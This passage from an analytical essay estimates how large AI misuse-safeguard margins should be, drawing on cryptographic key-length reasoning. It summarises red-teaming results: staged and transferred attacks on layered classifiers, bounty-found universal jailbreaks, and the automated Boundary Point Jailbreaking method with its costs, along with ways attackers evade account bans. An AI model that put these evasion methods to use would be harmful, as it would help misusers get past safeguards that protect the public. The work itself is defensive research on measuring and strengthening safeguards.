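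*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies what updating can achieve. Suppose there are infinitely many possible attacks and the defender permanently closes off one a day, in order, so attack number 500 stops working on day 500. Each attack eventually stops working, but on any given day others are still open, and an attacker needs only one.

They prove that each attack also gets covered eventually when testers find attacks by chance. The proof requires that testers always have some minimum chance of finding each open attack, that every repair works, and that later updates never undo a repair. Developers may struggle to meet the last two conditions, since further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

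If the number of attacks is finite, the defender can eventually stop them all, and the time this takes depends mainly on how many attacks each repair stops. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers come across one at random in each round. If each repair stops a single attack, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

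The second half of the paper is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. It isn't worth searching at all if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

On the left, *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and *μ* is the rate at which they repair a flaw that an attacker has exploited. On the right, *v* is the attacker's daily earnings from a working attack, *r* is the rate at which a unit of effort finds such an attack, and *c* is the price of a unit of effort.

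Because the two defensive rates multiply, doubling both deters an attacker whose search costs a quarter as much. In the growth test, *s* is 2 if the defender pays for both rates in full and divides the money well between them. This is better than anything measured for adversarial training or reasoning, but it follows from the assumption that flaws never get harder to find and fix as the easy ones run out. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numerical values for illustration rather than fitting them to real attacks.

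Under this condition, if attackers' effort gets 13 times cheaper in a year, as Epoch AI found for AI in general, the defender's two rates must together become 13 times higher to keep the balance. The cost of searching for flaws falls equally for a defender who uses the same models, so an unchanged testing budget could be enough, as long as repairs don't slow down.

Deterrence may still be too expensive to be worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, the best plan leaves the attacker with a 58% chance of success but repairs the damage faster. The expected duration of a compromise is then 0.25 time units, compared with 0.58 if the defender spends only on finding flaws.

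### When layers multiply

Extra layers may be the closest thing AI developers have to extra key bits. Suppose that each of several filters stops all but one in 1,000 of an attacker's attempts, independently of the others. With two filters, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million attempts, or 20 doublings. A third filter raises that to a billion. Each filter the defender adds multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1,000, so the attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of filters.

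An attacker who can see which filter blocked an attempt may do much better. They first spend about 1,000 attempts finding something that gets past one filter. They keep that part and spend another 1,000 attempts on the other filter. The total is about 2,000 attempts, or 11 doublings, and a third filter adds only another 1,000. If the same trick gets past both filters, 1,000 attempts are enough and the second filter adds nothing.

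Lenstra and Verheul give the example of a 14-character password that a system stores as two separate halves of seven. With 95 possible characters in each position, there are about 2^92 passwords, but an attacker who can check each half on its own needs at most 2^47 guesses. The user still has to remember all 14 characters, even though storing them this way cuts the maximum number of guesses by a factor of about 2^45.

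In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) show that something similar can happen to AI safeguards. They protected an open-weight model with input and output classifiers, then tested it on requests for clearly harmful information. They favoured the defence by setting the classifiers strictly enough to block 15% of harmless queries, far more than most users would tolerate. A standard attack, with 40 attempts at each request, never succeeded.

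The researchers then developed an attack in stages, dealing with the model and each classifier in turn. It succeeded on 71% of the requests. Developing it took 507 hours on an H100 GPU, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. The layers provided some protection, since the standard attack succeeded on more than 71% of requests against the model without classifiers.

The staged attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. To avoid needing that information, the team developed an attack on a different set of safeguards, which they controlled completely, and then used it against the target. This attack succeeded on 33% of the requests and took 15 GPU-hours to develop, or about $45 at the same price. To save time, the researchers chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They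 also expect this attack to fail against an output classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it.

These results are consistent with the effort of beating each layer simply adding up, but they can't establish this because nobody measured the effort needed to beat all the layers at once. Production classifiers may also be much stronger than the ones in this test. Even so, the team found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. With Claude Opus 4, attackers could see directly which component had blocked a message, and with GPT-5 they could work it out.

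McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer they come from. They also suggest sending every message through all the layers, even after one has blocked it, so that attackers can't tell from the response time which layer that was. Transferred attacks are harder to prevent. Developers can make them less effective by keeping their classifiers private and training them on data nobody else has, so that an attacker has no close copy to practise on.

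## Calculating how large the margin should be

To calculate the margin, a developer needs to know what the best attack costs today, how fast that cost is falling, the lowest cost that is acceptable, and how long the safeguard has to last. The developer can't learn the last two by attacking the model. The lowest acceptable cost depends on the attackers and the harm they could do. How long the safeguard has to last depends on how soon the developer can replace it if it fails.

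### From jailbreaking time to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to estimate harm from the time a jailbreak takes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose hosted model could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers act alone, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

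Experts write a set of harmful requests representing what someone misusing the model would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them has got answered over time. If the safeguards would have banned a red-teamer's account, the developer lets that person carry on but adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. This gives a curve *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

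The other inputs come from expert judgement. The experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (*a*), the damage if one of them succeeds (*D*), how long attackers keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. The expected harm is then

harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates the harm with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

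Safeguards reduce the harm by making each attempt take longer. If an attacker sends *Q* requests a day, the chance of success with safeguards, *p*′, satisfies

*p*′(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

where *p* is now the chance with an unprotected model. Suppose a novice using the unprotected model would send 300 requests in 30 days and by then have a 5% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 45 days, the novice reaches 5% only after 75 days, and many attackers will have given up before then.

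The model assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that safeguards affect them only by taking up their time. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false. They advise developers to choose values that overstate the risk, but warn that overstating it too much would be "crying wolf". They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more helpful than having no model.

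### Working back to a required cost

To find the required cost, a developer can run this calculation backwards, starting from an acceptable level of harm. The mathematics is simple if attackers give up at a steady rate, so that the share still trying after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is their average patience. Suppose also that a universal jailbreak takes time *E* to find and no effort to reuse. Every attacker then loses time *E* at the start, and the harm shrinks by a factor of e^(−*E*/*M*). The jailbreak therefore has to take at least

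*E* = *M* × ln(harm without safeguards / acceptable harm)

For biology, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm from AI that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

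The acceptable level of harm is a political choice. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), laws in California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These laws don't set a tolerable yearly average, but suppose a developer uses 50 expected deaths a year as its limit. The harm then has to shrink 240-fold, so the jailbreak has to take 5.5 times as long as attackers keep trying on average. If they keep trying for two months on average, the jailbreak has to take 11 months.

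Other experts expect less harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gain certain abilities. That increase amounts to about 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other estimate, and lowers the required time from 11 months to 6.4. Cutting the estimated harm tenfold therefore reduces the required time by less than half, while doubling the attackers' patience doubles it. A few fanatics who never give up could raise it much further.

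The required cost can also be a sum of money. A novice with less than $30,000 can't afford a jailbreak that costs more than that, but may get it for free if someone richer or more skilled finds it and posts it online. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore watches social media and black markets, and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. If a developer can't keep up with the jailbreaks people share, it should set the required cost at what the people likely to publish a jailbreak would spend on finding it.

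No one has shown that these attacks cost even $30,000. The prices that Timm and colleagues measured were about nine doublings short of that for Grok 4.5 and about seven for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound on the attack's cost is too low to show that either had any margin.

For criminals who want money, the required cost depends on how much they can earn from a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. A jailbreak that brings in $1,000 a day is worth $90,000 if it works for 90 days and $7,000 if it works for a week, so the required cost is lower when the developer blocks jailbreaks faster.

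### How long the safeguard has to last

Lenstra distinguishes between systems that people can change after a break and data that they can't protect again. A cipher only has to last until its users modify or replace it, but stored data has to stay unreadable for as long as it is sensitive.

A hosted model's safeguards, like the replaceable cipher, have to last from one measurement of the attack cost until the developer has noticed any cheaper attack and repaired the safeguards successfully. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to correct the problem once an evaluation shows that the risk is heading above the limit.

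To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually, because attackers still need months to finish their projects, and it passes the limit after three months. That leaves the developer time to repair the safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access to the model. The three-month figure depends on the example's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if attackers could do large-scale harm within days.

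Open-weight models are like the stored data, since nobody can recall the copies. Their safeguards have to last until the models' abilities are no longer dangerous or people can get the same abilities from a model without safeguards. Five years is a plausible planning figure, though nobody can know at release how long that will take.

### The margin formula

Let *L* be the service life, *H* the halving time and *J* the jump allowance. Over the service life the attack cost halves *L*/*H* times, so steady progress divides it by 2^(*L*/*H*). A sudden new attack may divide it again by up to *J*. For the cost to end no lower than the required cost, it has to start higher by both factors:

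margin = 2^(*L*/*H*) × *J*

Taking base-2 logarithms turns this into doublings:

margin in doublings = *L*/*H* + log₂ *J*

For the filter in the opening example, this gives 30/6 + log₂ 8 = 8 doublings, as before.

The cases below also use a jump allowance of 8. The shorter halving time is Epoch AI's average for the price of AI (3.24 months before rounding), and the longer one is the traditional figure for computing hardware. The last column applies each margin to a required cost of $30,000.

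| Case | Halvings during service life | Margin in doublings | Margin as a factor | Attack cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, patched within 3 months; halving time 3.2 months | 0.9 | about 4 | 15 | $450,000 |
| Open-weight model, 5 years; halving time 3.2 months | 18.5 | about 21.5 | 3 million | $90 billion |
| Open-weight model, 5 years; halving time 18 months | 3.3 | about 6.3 | 80 | $2.4 million |

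The hosted model's margin might be achievable, but proving it would be expensive. By the rule of three, testers would have to spend about $1.4 million on random search without finding a successful attack to show that one costs at least $450,000 on average.

The $90 billion in the second case makes no sense as a target, because an attacker with that much money could train their own model. Raising the cost of an attack above the price of getting the same abilities elsewhere adds no protection.

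Open-weight developers therefore need to know which halving time applies to them. Eighteen months is reasonable if attackers spend most of their money on hardware and their methods don't improve. If better methods also halve the computation an attack needs every 18 months, as Lenstra assumed for factoring, the halving time is nine months and the margin rises to about 800-fold, or nearly ten doublings. The halving time is 3.2 months if any sufficiently capable model can do most of the attacker's work.

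For the hosted model, making the halving time half as long would add less than one doubling to the margin, while raising the jump allowance from 8 to 64 would add three. For an open-weight model with a halving time of 3.2 months, the same change to the halving time would add 18.5 doublings, and the larger jump allowance would again add three. Sudden discoveries are therefore the main concern for models with short service lives, and how fast attacks get cheaper is the main concern for models with long ones.

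### Jumps too large to allow for

A jump allowance of 8 covers only modest surprises. Expert guidance alone improved the hit rate in FAR.AI's test more than eightfold, and the July 2026 attack on seven-round AES was at least 200 times faster than its predecessor.

HAWK's loss of 26 doublings would have exhausted all three margins in the table, including the one that requires an attack to cost $90 billion. For the hosted model's jump allowance to cover a loss that large, an attack today would have to cost nearly $4 trillion.

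No developer can plan for that, so developers have to protect against the largest jumps by reacting quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the safeguards lose all their strength at once, which is worse than what happened to HAWK, but the developer still has time to act. Adding doublings to a hosted model's margin may therefore help less than noticing a new jailbreak a few weeks sooner. An open-weight developer can't respond this way once the weights are released, which is a reason to choose a larger jump allowance for those models' safeguards.

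### What a margin costs

Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean a band of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block for being close to dangerous ones. It made this band wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the classifiers would block more honest requests. This kind of margin isn't a ratio of costs, although an attacker presumably has to work harder to find a request outside a wider band.

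Anthropic set the margin for biology so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and those users were sent to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate honest biologists, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In June, Anthropic apologised for hiding another of Fable's safeguards from users. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) at the time that people might see more wrongly blocked requests while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

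Whether a larger margin is worth its cost depends on the harm it would prevent. In the biology example, expected deaths stay at 50 a year if a jailbreak takes 5.5 times the attackers' average patience. If the safeguard has no margin beyond that, halving the jailbreak time raises expected deaths to about 775 a year, and halving it again raises them to about 3,050. The source of the harm estimate equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, so the first halving adds about $6 billion of expected harm a year. Doubling the margin to prevent this would be worthwhile even if it cost honest users $500 million a year, but it could not be worth that cost if the harm at stake were only $10 million a year.

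The harm that a security margin does to legitimate users is hard to measure. A student who gets a worse answer about cell division loses little, but a blocked researcher might have been working on a vaccine. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often they block harmless requests, along with how easily people can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes restrictions for them. Such a programme reduces the harm to legitimate users, because the strictest filters then apply only to people the developer doesn't know.

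Computation may be a smaller obstacle, at least for modest margins. If the effort needed for an attack grew in proportion to the amount of adversarial training, a 15-fold margin for Canale's largest model would take about 0.5% as much computation as its original training, and an 80-fold margin would take 2.4%. A 3-million-fold margin would take 900 times as much computation as the original training. These estimates are optimistic, because Howe and colleagues measured slower growth in attack effort.

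For attackers who want money, Majumdar and Chavan work out when a defender should pay for complete deterrence. They compare what each side has to spend to find flaws at a given rate. With the speed of repair fixed, deterrence is worth buying if the defender's price is at most

(defender's daily loss / attacker's daily earnings) / 2

times the attacker's price. If extortion earns the attacker $1,000 a day and costs the defender $100,000, the defender can pay up to 50 times as much as the attacker for the same rate of discovery. For a simple theft, where one side gains what the other loses, deterrence is worthwhile only if the defender can search at half the attacker's price. Otherwise the defender should buy less protection and accept some successful attacks. The rule counts only the defender's own losses, so a developer who followed it would spend too little on preventing harm to everyone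 else.

### Using guesses without false precision

Many of these inputs are guesses, and putting them in a formula can make the result look more precise than it is. Lenstra had the same problem with key lengths and gave two sets of estimates. An RSA key that has to last until 2030 needs 1,698 bits if we are optimistic about the machines attackers will build, and 2,064 bits if we are cautious. He also explained how to change the required attack cost. Someone who would have trusted DES until 1990 instead of 1982, for example, can lower it from 40 million dollar-days to 1 million. He told readers to rely on the approximate sizes and growth rates, not the exact figures.

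AI developers could publish their margins in the same way. The table below uses the slowest, average and fastest rates at which Epoch AI found AI prices falling, again with a jump allowance of 8.

| Yearly fall in attack cost | Hosted model, 3 months | Open-weight model, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 12-fold margin | 18,000-fold margin |
| 13-fold | 15-fold margin | 3 million-fold margin |
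| 75-fold | 24-fold margin | 19 billion-fold margin |

The figures for the hosted model differ by only one doubling, so a developer could plan with them, though changing the jump allowance would widen the range. The figures for the open-weight model differ by 20 doublings. The highest is unrealistic because prices fall 75-fold a year only when an ability is new, but the rest of the range is still too wide to use. The objection about false precision is therefore right for the open-weight model, and the developer needs better evidence on the halving time before choosing a margin.

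Cryptographers' estimates, too, depend on how they weigh the resources an attack uses. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, reports a system's strength across a range of weightings. ML-KEM-768, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, has a strength of 186 bits against known attacks if memory use is ignored, which is less than the 192 bits of AES-192. If memory use counts even slightly, ML-KEM-768 is stronger. *GAUGE* also distinguishes the gap between a system's claimed strength and the best known attack from the gap between that claim and what has been proved. For AES and nearly every other cipher in use, almost none of the claimed strength has been proved, so confidence in them also rests on failed attacks.

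Anterola and colleagues have published rough inputs for AI. They calculate the harm from cyberattacks as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage from each success. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

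They present their inputs as illustrative assumptions and vary some of them. Everything else depends on the current yearly damage from cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5% target would become about 7% at the low end of that range and 0.7% at the high end. If AI also helped defenders stop most common cybercrime, the added harm would drop to about $31 billion. They rely only on the result that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, because it holds across the whole range of current damage estimates.

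Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase a risk is hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns much from it. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses human and simulated experts to estimate the inputs for nine kinds of cyberattack and states the uncertainty of each estimate.

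The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a trial that tested how much language models help people with laboratory work. Their forecasts also moved closer together. They said that if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely.

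## Refusal training and classifiers on hosted models

In the earlier example of a hosted model, where repairs take up to three months and attackers can spend $30,000, the best attack should cost about $450,000 today. Developers rely mainly on refusal training and classifiers to make attacks that expensive.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the same network that processes a request also determines whether it is refused. A classifier leaves the model unchanged and scores text by how dangerous it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message or cuts off the answer.

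Besides classifiers that check messages and answers, developers use activation classifiers, or probes, which check the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI added probes to GPT-5.6. According to the security company NeuralTrust, they pause the answer if they detect signs that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to continue.

Against skilled attackers, classifiers have helped much more than refusal training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, took prompts from people who had tried to break a guarded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran a sample of them against versions with fewer safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time with no safeguards and 14% with refusal training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. In attempts per success, refusal training was worth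 0.2 of a doubling and the two classifiers together 4.8. (The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because attackers had reworded their questions until the answers were less harmful.)

Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a little over two halvings. OpenAI also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. These are the company's own tests, and attacks designed for the new model could do better.

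### What a developer can strengthen

Developers of hosted models have several ways to make attacks harder, and each has some cost to ordinary users.

| Change | Effect on attackers | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier threshold | Fewer harmful messages score low enough to pass | More refusals of honest requests |
| Larger classifier | Some disguises that fool a small classifier stop working | Slower or more expensive answers |
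| More layers | One attack has to get past all of them | Delays, and mistaken refusals from each layer |
| Account checks and bans | Failed attempts use up accounts | Identity checks, less privacy and some mistaken bans |
| Faster patching | Each jailbreak works for less time | More monitoring, and new mistaken refusals after hasty updates |

Sharma and colleagues first decided how many mistaken refusals they would accept. For example, the whole system could raise the refusal rate on one public collection of conversations by at most half a percentage point. Within such limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. This makes sense for a commercial product, but it means the developer starts from how much inconvenience users will tolerate and accepts whatever attack difficulty results, instead of starting from a required difficulty.

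Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. They also found that more training data helped. But they measured detection rates, so we can't tell how much more work a larger classifier makes for an attacker who adapts to it.

A developer can also be stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares most people extra refusals, but a security researcher who looks like an attacker may lose access to legitimate help.

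### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training writes both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the developers translate, rephrase and disguise them to resemble known jailbreaks. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

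Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model protected by the prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

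A revised version used smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The average number of attempts per success therefore rose about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. The revised version refused about one more ordinary conversation in 260 (0.38 percentage points), a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. It also used 23.7% more compute.

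In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a system of this kind. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

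At $100 an hour for everyone's time, finding that universal jailbreak cost $370,000. On the third day, Anthropic had offered only $20,000 for it. A criminal might not find anyone willing to sell at that price, but the reward was within the $30,000 budget in the earlier example.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were detailed enough, which a novice would otherwise have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the result shows how well they resisted attacks without patching.

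### Better protection for less computing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model put back together. They could also have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to an output classifier checking the answer without the question.

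Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier could raise many more false alarms because the exchanges it flagged went to the second classifier instead of being refused outright.

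In the production version, a probe does this screening. It multiplies each of the model's internal values by a weight and sums the results to score each token. Because the model has already computed those values, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

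One unusual token could set off a false alarm, so the system uses a running average of the probe's scores. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier and combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems that paid red-teamers tried to break. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

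| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Attempts per serious break | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

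The figure of 3.5 is relative to the older classifiers. If those added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as they did in 2025, the new system adds less than 1%. It refuses about one exchange in 2,000. But in the team's tests, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so the system may refuse scientists more often than other users.

The number of attempts per serious break rose by 1.9 doublings from the oldest design to the newest. This estimate rests on a single break of the newest system, and if the two systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would still do this well about one time in seven. The computing results are much more certain. They show that better protection doesn't always require more computing, since the system that used the least did at least as well as the other three.

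Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak for all eight questions. By the rule of three, finding one probably takes at least 580 hours on average, or $58,000 at $100 an hour. This is nearly one doubling above the $30,000 requirement but three doublings below the $450,000 target. To show that the system met the target, testers would have to spend almost eight times as many hours without finding such a jailbreak.

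The bound covers only people like those in the bounty programme. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two separate classifiers either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Expert hours, from 2025 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best record of how long experts need. It measured the time an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biology on two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took ten minutes, with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The time rose about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. At $100 an hour, the cost of an attack rose from $17 to $700, still more than five doublings short of $30,000. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

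Davies, who leads some of this testing, calls time a "pretty rough metric", and results vary widely. One model took about five hours to break on harmful biology requests but ten minutes on other harmful requests, a difference of almost five doublings. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others five hours.

Davies attributes the gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on hard science questions with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

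By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it kept finding them in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

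The six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards is about five doublings of the ten minutes that non-biological requests took in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the models and requests differ. The increase would fit with developers extending to cyberattacks the kind of protection they first built for biology. But nothing in the 2026 figures indicates that experts now need days or weeks instead of hours.

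### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

All these figures depend on how the expert searches, and in February 2026 the institute published a method that automates much of the search. Earlier automated attacks struggled with the best classifiers because an attacker learns only whether the system blocked a message. If it blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell which came closest. The new method, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by starting with easier targets and choosing tests that reveal small improvements.

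The method, BPJ, produces text that hides harmful requests from the classifier. The team used it against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5, with biology questions that had not been used in the search. A separate, simple human-written jailbreak got past the models' refusal training, which was much easier to defeat than the classifiers.

| Target | Cost of the search | Queries | Average score before | Average score after |
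|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | $330 | 660,000 | 0% | 25.5%, or 68% with basic follow-up prompting |
| GPT-5's input classifier | $210 | 800,000 | 0% | 75.6% |

The score is the share of expected technical details in the answers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. The Claude attack dates from 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began trying its probe-based system on live traffic, so it doesn't show how well that system would have resisted the attack.

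In the public challenge, one universal jailbreak took $370,000 worth of people's time. With BPJ, another cost $330, or ten doublings less. The comparison is approximate because the two attacks faced different versions of the classifiers. Still, the earlier calculations allowed for a jump of a factor of 8, or three doublings, and this drop is seven doublings larger.

The $330 leaves out the months of research that went into BPJ. One person working on it for three months at $100 an hour would add about $50,000, and the project had several researchers. Copying the method is also hard for now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute has withheld some details. This difficulty protects the classifiers from most novices, at least until AI agents can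 reproduce the method for them or somebody shares a working program.

### What bans add to the cost

The researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On a normal account, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. The number of accounts an attacker needs is roughly

accounts = queries × share flagged / flags allowed per account

Suppose the system flags half of the 660,000 queries and bans an account after 100 flags. The attacker then needs 3,300 accounts. If each costs $10 to set up, the search costs about $33,000 instead of $330, a gain of 6.7 doublings. Banning accounts after ten flags would raise the cost to about $330,000. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how account bans can make an attack expensive even when the computing costs little.

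Such a rule can only be so strict before it bans honest users. If the system wrongly flags one message in 2,000, someone who sends 50 a day would be flagged every 40 days on average and take more than a year to reach ten flags. A biologist who sends as many messages but sets off the classifier once in every 100 would reach ten in 20 days. A developer could have a person review such accounts before banning them, or offer verification to researchers, but both take time and give the developer more information about its users.

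Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts so that none stands out. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many conversations. A search like BPJ requires a huge number of related messages, and a system that groups them could ban all the accounts involved at once. An attacker might avoid this by practising on a close copy of the classifier, though attacks that work on the copy don't always work on the original.

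Bans make it harder to find a jailbreak but do little to stop people from using a finished one, because a good jailbreak rarely gets flagged. Developers have to patch finished jailbreaks.

### How far patching can replace a margin

Patching forces an attacker to find a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working. If a project needs *R* harmful answers, the attacker can use *Q* a day and each jailbreak lasts *T* days, the attacker needs about

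number of jailbreaks = *R* / (*Q* × *T*)

The novice in the earlier example needed 300 answers over 30 days, or ten a day. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day of its first use, the novice needs 30 jailbreaks, which adds 4.9 doublings to the attack cost. If blocking takes a week, the novice needs five, which adds 2.3 doublings. If it takes a month, blocking adds nothing to this novice's attack cost.

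The gain depends on the attacker needing time between questions, for example to do laboratory work. In a test, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can get all the answers at once, before a daily patch takes effect. Clymer and colleagues suggest running the patching process every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number should be the most requests a real attacker could benefit from in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can also test patching separately on more cases in which they have found one.

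*Rapid Response* (2024), which studies how to block new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, lists three conditions for relying on patches. The developer must notice a jailbreak quickly and update the system quickly, and a single harmful answer must not do much damage.

Successful jailbreaks are hard to notice because the live classifiers have already missed them. To find them, developers can run slower checks on past conversations, pay for reports and search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after release. An attacker who has saved several unrelated jailbreaks can still switch to another as soon as one is patched.

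A quick patch may also block only one version of an attack. After the developer blocks a text that BPJ produced, an attacker can run the program again for another $330. Using the same assumptions about accounts and the novice's 300 answers, the whole project would cost:

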